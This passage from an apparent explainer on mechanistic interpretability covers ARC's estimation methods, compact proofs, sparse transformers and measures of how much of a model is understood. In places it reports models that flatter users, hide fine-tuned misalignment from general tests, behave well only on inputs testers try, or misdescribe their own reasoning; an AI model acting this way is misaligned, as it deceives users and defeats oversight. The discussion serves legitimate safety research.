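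Potts rejects the view that engineering can do without theory, since structural engineers need models of wind. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved a model, saying that the discovery of attention heads that copy earlier patterns, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Others expect simple designs, once made large enough, to outperform designs customised with human knowledge. Potts answers that improvements based on interpretability need not be customised in that way. For example, researchers who studied how models represent word order found methods that made much longer inputs possible, which simply enlarging the old method would not have achieved.

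He concedes most on safety, where he had no success story to offer in August 2025. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions, all without using circuits. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

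### When one level is not enough

The flattery was easy to see, and OpenAI could change the training that caused it. A developer in that position may not need to know which neurons were involved. Internal evidence matters more when a model has changed internally but its behaviour still looks normal, as happened in Wang and colleagues' models when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all the misaligned answers from Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original harmful data. Developers therefore need to test such prompts too. Checking whether the persona features are still active on them could reveal a remaining problem that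 the answers do not show.

Features alone would not have been enough either. Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million features, and they knew which ones to test because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still came in the top 100. But they would have needed to measure some harmful behaviour to find out which of those 100 caused harm.

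## The view that models must be proved or built to be understandable

Some researchers think a convincing explanation of a trained model is not enough. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, for example, but nobody could use it to calculate how often the model would give harmful advice. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that a computer can use to calculate such a number. Others, including a team at OpenAI, change the training so that the finished model has few enough connections for people to follow.

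### Estimating behaviour without running the model

Estimating a failure rate by sampling test inputs takes an enormous number of runs if failures are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds one time in a million, independently of the others, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew how the conditions combined could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three results. As with the relief valves, the answer would be far too low if the conditions had a shared cause.

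The Center calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network. The term has no exact definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an estimate should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs in a row. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would include those hundred outputs but stay at 0 for all other inputs until someone supplied a structural reason for the pattern. This makes sense for a model that may recognise tests and behave well on every input the testers try, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

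The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The method also takes as input an explanation of the particular network, which a computer must be able to use but a person need not understand. The explanation can be as long as the network itself, which avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that a short account of a huge model must leave things out. But people would then have to trust a calculation they could not follow.

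### Proving that a model picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a model makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 copies of a small transformer, each from a different random starting point, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward neurons. On average, the copies were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

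The researchers found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 3, 50, 47, the number 50 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as 47, and the head copies almost nothing else. They used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs that the accuracy is at least a certain figure:

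| Proof | Use of the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | None | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | Some | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases and bound parts separately | All | About 2 million | 70.2% |

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The longest proof tries them all, so its figure is exact.

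The middle proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. For example, among sequences that end in 47 and have 50 as their largest number, if the model is right on all those made only from 50, 47 and 12, and on all those made only from 50, 47 and 3, it must also be right on those made from all four numbers. The proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every sequence, but it proves a lower accuracy because it counts a sequence as wrong whenever it can't show that all the simpler ones are right.

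The shortest proof in the table assumes the worst about all numbers well below the largest, instead of checking each one separately. It also bounds different parts of the calculation separately, so, like the earlier "Rome" and "Paris" proof, it can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, suppose the lead of the right answer is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input number. For one value of that number the parts are 0 and 10, and for another they are 10 and 0. The lead is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on that number can move most of it into the first part before looking for the minimum, which recovers the 10. Without this step, the proved accuracy fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

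Understanding the model therefore made the proofs shorter, and mistakes in that understanding made them weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. When the proofs assumed that attention depends only on a number's size, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted this assumption more closely. But the task is unusually easy to specify, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model.

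### Worst cases and best guesses

The main obstacle to longer proofs of this kind is that small errors nobody can explain add up. Attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

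Suppose a calculation has 100 errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, the size of their sum will typically be about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. Ruling this out means proving that the errors have no hidden pattern, which is often extremely hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, but nobody has proved it.

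In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It proposes heuristic explanations instead, which assume no pattern exists unless someone has pointed one out. The Center applied this approach to a model that picks the largest of several numbers, and the resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

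Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic estimate can also be badly wrong. If the 100 errors did share a cause, the estimate would be 10 when the true number would be 100. The Center's answer is to search for patterns so thoroughly that the estimate is unlikely to change. That gives weaker assurance than a proof, especially if a model's dangerous behaviour depends on a pattern the search missed.

The Center measures surprise in bits to judge when a search has gone far enough. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

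1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row are worth 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and the outputs are now worth 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
3. The bottom half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this costs 23 bits, including the 1 bit for the last gate, and leaves nothing to explain.

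The Center considers an explanation of a trained network complete when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the network.

### Thirty-two parameters, but not 432

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. The Center has spent the longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each:

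| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest of these models multiplies each of its two numbers by an amount that depends on which neurons are active, then compares the results. In some cases the two amounts must be equal for the model to be right every time, but training made them equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048. The researchers used this mismatch to calculate the model's error rate, 1 in 13,000, with a handful of operations. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They could also write down a version of the model that is never wrong.

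They did this by checking every combination of active neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-parameter model, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-parameter model, they had to look for features instead.

The researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far with one number left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, the maximum is 9 without the 3, 7 without the 9, and 9 without the 7. The maximum that differs from the other two, 7, is the second-largest number. A network they designed by hand uses ten such maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could match only five of the trained model's 16 neurons to parts of this scheme. Most of the other neurons have many more connections.

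This would be a good explanation by the standards of much interpretability research. It identifies some of the features, describes how the model computes them and shows that the method can work. It doesn't explain why the model gets nearly 5 per cent of lists wrong, which a safety engineer would particularly want to know. The Center says that estimating this model's accuracy as well as sampling does, with the same amount of computation, would be a major research breakthrough.

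### Starting with untrained networks

The Center has had more success with untrained networks. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random runs instead would typically give an error of about 0.06.

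*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with several layers and random weights. Without running the network on any input, the method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. It can track the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for greater accuracy, how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

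For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 per cent when a sample using the same amount of computation would have had only about a 1 in 100 chance of containing the event. The current program often has a longer running time than sampling because the researchers have not seriously tried to optimise it. AIcrowd, which organised a contest with the Center to find better methods, notes that the approach breaks down as networks get deeper.

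Random weights also make the problem easier, because training creates patterns that these approximations miss. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls good estimates for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". The Center hopes to start with an explanation of the random network and update it after each step of training. Following the training may be necessary, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism in this way, examining them only after training would be hopeless in the worst case.

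Much of this plan does not exist yet. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center's team does not yet have a non-trivial example, one it fully understands, of finding and using such structure. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of a bad outcome and a way to describe the prompts that real people send. Analysing the model that picks the largest number required neither, because its task was exact and every sequence was equally likely.

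### Rules that a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use models they can understand instead. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the rest, and the person relying on it may not know which cases those are.

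One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Rudin reported that a short list of rules that a program had learned from data was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court has the right age and record, and can argue against the rule itself.

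Rudin argued that a readable model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her argument is most persuasive for data such as ages and numbers of offences, where each column already means something. It is much less persuasive for a chatbot, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can turn tokens into essays and computer programs.

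### A transformer with most of its weights at zero

A less strict version of Rudin's idea is to keep the transformer but limit its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. An ordinary neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in the residual stream. Limiting each neuron to a few of these numbers makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many places.

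After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. If the weights were 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 and the limit was two, the result would be 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The researchers started with all the weights available and gradually tightened the limit. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

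The researchers trained the models on Python code, then gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

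The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The models could still do the tasks with only the circuits left, and performed far worse when only the circuits were removed.

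In another task, the model had to decide whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two. One part of the model detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would exceed it, with an average of 0.2, but two among 40 tokens would not, with an average of 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same problem with long lists.

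This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen. However, they studied only three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day, and they chose tasks that looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without knowing the task.

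*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and tried to explain single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. Only the non-zero weights are a useful test, because a weight of zero does nothing and is trivial to explain.

### What the zeros cost

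Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce the difference, but processors work most efficiently on full tables of numbers, and zeros scattered through a table do little to speed them up.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 16,000 times as many parameters. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers accept that some abilities of stronger models may have no simple description.

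### Can either approach reach the largest models?

Gao and colleagues want to use sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. They don't expect to build a readable frontier model by making it sparse, but they suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. This would help if sparse and ordinary models learn similar circuits, and their shared weakness on long lists is some evidence that they do.

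They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark in the sparse model to the signal for a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Translating a whole frontier model would be far too expensive, so they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow subject such as deception or refusals. Like a transcoder's replacement model, the bridged model might still compute the same output differently from the original.

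Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center, answers the objection about scale in *Returning to ARC*. He admits that nobody can look inside GPT-5.6 and calculate how often it will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem. But he points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation, and he thinks language models differ from those cases only in being more complex. Training finds the model automatically, and he hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanation without using much more computation.

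Christiano considers this second hope much riskier and gives it less than an even chance. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the Center's approach is going to fail, he thinks its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

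The 432-parameter model is a fair early test of his optimism. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who claims to understand one fully should be able to explain how a far smaller network does it. Researchers with narrower aims, such as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, don't need to pass this test.

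## How much of a model's computation do the explanations cover?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in a language model have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. These figures measure different things. "Per cent understood" could mean the share of neurons that have a label, the share of the variation in activations that a method reconstructs, how well the model still predicts text when only the explained parts are running, or the share of its behaviours that someone has explained.

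In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Whether it is widening depends partly on how it is measured.

### One model, four scores

Suppose a model has ten neurons, and each one adds to a different number in the state. Neuron 1 fires strongly on dangerous requests, so its output has a variance of 91. The other nine have a variance of 1 each. The model has four tasks: finishing dates, closing brackets, naming capitals and refusing dangerous requests. Only refusing requires neuron 1, and it also requires some of the other neurons.

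Suppose one researcher explains neuron 1 of ten neurons in a model, and another explains the other nine. To score each explanation, they set the neurons it leaves out to their average activations and measure the loss, which is higher when the model's predictions are worse. The loss is 2 for the full model, 6 with all ten neurons at their averages, 5 with only neuron 1 running, and 2.4 with only the other nine running.

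| Measure | Neuron 1 explained | Other nine explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a label | 10% | 90% |
| Variance accounted for | 91% | 9% |
| Loss recovered | (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 25% | (6 − 2.4)/(6 − 2) = 90% |
| Behaviours reproduced | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The second explanation scores 90 per cent on two measures but leaves out how the model refuses dangerous requests, which a safety engineer would probably ask about first. Such requests are rare in ordinary text, so failing to refuse them hardly changes the average loss. Variance can mislead in real models too. In Claude, the J-space held less than a tenth of the variance, but changing it altered the model's answers more often than changing the rest did.

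A method can also preserve information in a form that the model can't use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders trained to keep what a newly fitted readout could extract from the activations. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover the model's own later layers, whose weights stay fixed. In the earlier example, the state (2, 0, 2) gave "Rome" a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 2. If a reconstruction swapped the last two numbers, a new readout could learn to swap them back, but the model's later layers would receive (2, 2, 0) and the model would output "Paris".

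### What a reconstruction costs the model

The usual test of a sparse autoencoder is to insert it into the model. At one layer, researchers replace the real activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as normal, and measure how much the loss rises. Many papers then convert the result into "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with autoencoder − original loss) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss)

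One reply to a 2024 forum note gives plausible figures for a model's loss: 2 originally, 3 with the autoencoder, and 13 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder avoids 10 of the 11 points of loss that zeroing adds, so it scores 91 per cent. But setting a layer's whole state to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Even guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give a lower loss, 11.5. With a baseline loss of 6 instead of 13, the same autoencoder would score only 75 per cent.

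A more informative question is how much training one would need to reach the degraded model's loss. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by 10 per cent. For a model with an original loss of 2 and a baseline of 13:

| Loss after the replacement | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
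|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 99.5% | About half |
| 2.22 | 98% | A tenth |
| 2.47 | 96% | A hundredth |
| 3.00 | 91% | About 1/7,000 |

On this scale, the same rise in loss also counts for more if the original model was better. On the same curve, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 10, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 540.

Two years before he and his colleagues published their parameter decomposition, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder on GPT-4. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a circuit takes several at once, which could reduce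 performance further.

There seems to be no newer estimate of this kind for an autoencoder on a large model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the measure Bushnaq criticised, reporting loss recovered against a zero baseline, alongside reconstruction error, for the small model Pythia-70M. The closest recent figure comes from Bushnaq's parameter decomposition, which predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. That test was more demanding because it covered the whole model instead of one layer, but the model was tiny.

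Equivalent compute has weaknesses as a measure. One reply to Bushnaq pointed out that the right curve is hard to find for a given model. An autoencoder that loses a lot of compute by this measure may also still be useful for a particular job. Average loss is a poor guide to which abilities have gone, since a strong model might lose 95 per cent of its circuits and still get the most common next words roughly right. Others in the discussion suggested giving the degraded model ordinary ability tests in each subject, or talking to it, to find out how it had become worse.

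A perfect reconstruction of a model's computation is not in itself an explanation. Bushnaq noted that a network's own neurons reproduce the model exactly, because they are the model. Researchers therefore have to measure coverage differently for neurons, such as by counting how many it takes to produce a prediction.

### Fourteen thousand neurons or 286,000

In November 2026, inneratom-ai published a study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues had earlier silenced one model's weakest activations on each token, which raised its loss by 2.9 per cent. Inneratom-ai repeated this test on the 23 models and looked for the smallest share of neurons that could stay active without the loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent.

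In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The three other families of dense models, which have no router and run all their neurons on every token, showed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling of size |
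|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | About 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | About 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | About 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | About 18% |

The last column, calculated from the models' nominal sizes, accounts for Gemma 3 covering a much wider range of sizes than Granite. In every family, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than model size.

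Someone who thinks neurons are readable can point out that nearly four-fifths of the largest Gemma model's neurons can be ignored on any one token, and that this share rises with model size. A sceptic can answer that the number of neurons left to read rises too. At one second per neuron, reading a label for every neuron needed for a single token would take about four hours for the smallest Gemma model and 79 hours for the largest.

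The study is a post on the LessWrong forum, the first there by its little-known authors, and nobody else has repeated it yet. The counts also depend on the method. Ranking neurons by activation may keep some whose output hardly matters, so a better ranking might need fewer neurons. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share from about 18 per cent to 12. The 2.9 per cent limit isn't strict, because on the illustrative curve above it is equivalent to losing nearly half of the training compute.

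These counts are compatible with the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "is" and "are", because the two tests measure different things. The circuit has to account for only one choice, with the other neurons held at their averages on similar sentences, so it doesn't have to include most of what the model needs to process the sentence at all. The count of 286,000 includes whatever the model needs to predict any next word nearly as well as before. Neither test covers the attention heads, which run as normal in both.

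### Could Hilton and Cammarata both be right?

*Media Monitor* reports Hilton's figure of less than 0.01 per cent but gives no calculation for it. He is probably using a stricter standard than whether a neuron has a label, because 0.01 per cent of the neurons in DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be about 7,200, and automated tools could label more than that fairly quickly.

The Alignment Research Center requires an explanation to let someone calculate how well the model performs, so a label on a neuron counts only if it helps with that calculation. The Center does not fully understand even its own 432-parameter model, so the share of a frontier model that anyone can explain to this standard is close to zero.

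Cammarata says that a person who looks at a neuron can usually understand it, while Hilton is talking about how much researchers understand now. Both can be right, because a neuron can be understandable before anyone has studied it.

Even if we had correctly labelled 90 per cent of a model's neurons, we might have complete explanations for only a tiny share of its outputs. Suppose that explaining a certain output requires understanding 100 neurons, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being correctly labelled, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 labels are correct is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. Requiring every label to be correct is extreme, since an account with one wrong label may still be useful. But the example shows that most neurons could be readable while we still understand almost none of the computations.

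Labels for a model's parts might also leave out the principle by which it works. Bushnaq wrote in 2024 that he did not understand how GPT-4 could talk, just as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla could move. He wanted to know the equivalent of the combustion engine rather than the details of every plate and cable. His test was whether he could, without using training, sketch a program that could talk. One person who replied doubted that such a sketch exists for a language model. Others suggested starting with models of one or two layers that write simple children's stories.

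Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shift reflects a judgement about what is urgent and doesn't show that complete coverage is impossible, but one of the groups best placed to achieve it is now putting more of its effort into other work.

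### When one component takes over from another

Researchers can estimate how much each component contributes to an output by ablation, which means switching off each component in turn and recording how much the output changes. These estimates do not add up to 100 per cent because some components have backups. In one case, when researchers switched off an attention head, another head that had been idle took over.

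Removing one component at a time can mismeasure how much each contributes. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0 per cent of the credit, although together they account for all of it. If the answer needs both, each gets 100 per cent. Averaging a component's effect over every order of removal gives each 50 per cent in both cases. But this is impractical for a large model, because even 20 components have more than a million combinations, and the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons for a token.

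Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths. This helps explain why they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong.

An explanation can cover everything a model does in normal operation and still leave out the backup components that take over when others fail. An engineer would consider this a serious omission. If a pressure vessel has two relief valves and its diagram shows only one, the diagram describes normal operation correctly, but nobody can use it to work out what happens when that valve sticks.

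### From one token to a whole task

Most of the behaviours that researchers have explained consist of producing a single token, such as "Austin", "95" or a closing quotation mark. An agent writes thousands of tokens, and the pages and files it reads depend on what it did earlier. An attribution graph takes an hour or two to read, and the researchers who make these graphs find them satisfactory for about a quarter of prompts. Reading one for each token of a 10,000-token run would take between five and ten years of full-time work. Most of those tokens need no explanation, but an analyst would still have to identify the ones that do.

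*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard methods to one common fault. An agent working on live websites had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page, but it sometimes invented one. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list instead of clicking the available "Shop" link. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and could take at most ten steps per task. It invented 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions.

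A linear probe could partly predict these failures before the agent wrote any tokens. It scored a random invented action above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of bad actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent, and steering would have caused roughly half of the remaining errors.

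The steering is a useful fix, but it explains little. It lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and ready-made sparse autoencoders showed no interpretable features behind the invented actions.

The researchers also looked for the components responsible for the invented actions. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold could make the agent fail, but it then produced meaningless strings, such as a long row of zeros, while its natural mistakes were sensible phrases like "Search make, model, or keyword". The best combination of changes tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward layers. It corrected 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. Amplifying the heads in layer 27 as well corrected fewer invented actions and spoiled 27.6 per cent of the valid ones.

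Patching did not work well either, because it needs two runs that differ in only one respect. The researchers tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's correct choice from the list of actions. The agent then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases, and after one different action the two runs were on different pages with different histories, so they could no longer be compared.

The agent also had a backup outside its neurons, in its record of past actions. Scrambling the model's representation of the action list changed the agent's decision only when the list was the sole source of the answer. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and recovered it from that record. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that circuit methods assume a small, stable set of components and positions, which an agent may not have. One fault in one small model can't show that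 agents in general lack such a set, and the probe's success suggests that at least part of the decision was easy to find.

### An experiment that could settle it

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent. But checking individual labels will not settle the dispute with Hilton, who could accept every label and still say that nobody understands how the neurons work together.

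A better test would replace neurons' activations with ones simulated from written descriptions and measure how well the model still works. Tigges and colleagues have already done this for a single neuron's strong activations. Researchers could do the same for 10 neurons at once, then 100, then 1,000, and continue towards all the neurons the model uses to process a token. At each stage, they would report the equivalent training compute and the results on a range of tasks chosen before anyone wrote the descriptions. If the errors stayed small as researchers replaced more neurons, the descriptions would together explain the model, at least in its feed-forward layers. If performance collapsed after a few hundred replacements, the descriptions would be missing an important part of what the neurons do.

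The full version would take a lot of compute. For the largest Gemma model, a text of 1,000 tokens would need about 286 million simulated activations, and the attention heads would need their own explanations. Whole agent runs would be an even harder test. If the replacements changed the agent's action in only 1 per cent of steps, the agent would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without departing from the original run.

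## Are the explanations true, and do they predict new behaviour?

An explanation can cover a model's whole computation and still be false. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described a complete and correct method that it had not used. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output.

Four tests help to show whether an explanation is faithful. Take the claim that certain features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent Texas and lead the model from "Dallas" to "Austin":

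- Changing the named components should change the output as the explanation predicts. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones should produce "Sacramento", and it did.
- Equally large changes to unrelated components should not have the same effect.
- The method should find nothing comparable where there is nothing to find, for example in a model with random parameters.
- The explanation should predict what the model does on inputs that nobody used to find it, such as a question about Houston.

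An experiment can appear to pass one of these tests for the wrong reason.

### A patch that opens a new pathway

Researchers usually think of features as directions, so they often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use.

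Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input of *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is "disconnected" because it copies the input but has a weight of 0 in the output. The second is "dormant" because it could affect the output but is always zero.

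Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching the first or second unit alone leaves it at 1. But the researcher could also patch the direction (1, 1, 0), which measures the sum of the first two units:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5, so the sum of the first two is 1 in one run and 5 in the other.
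2. The patch sets this sum to 5. It leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, including the difference between the first two units, which is 1.
3. Two numbers with a sum of 5 and a difference of 1 are 3 and 2, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The patch gives the second unit a value of 2, which it never has in a normal run, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output.

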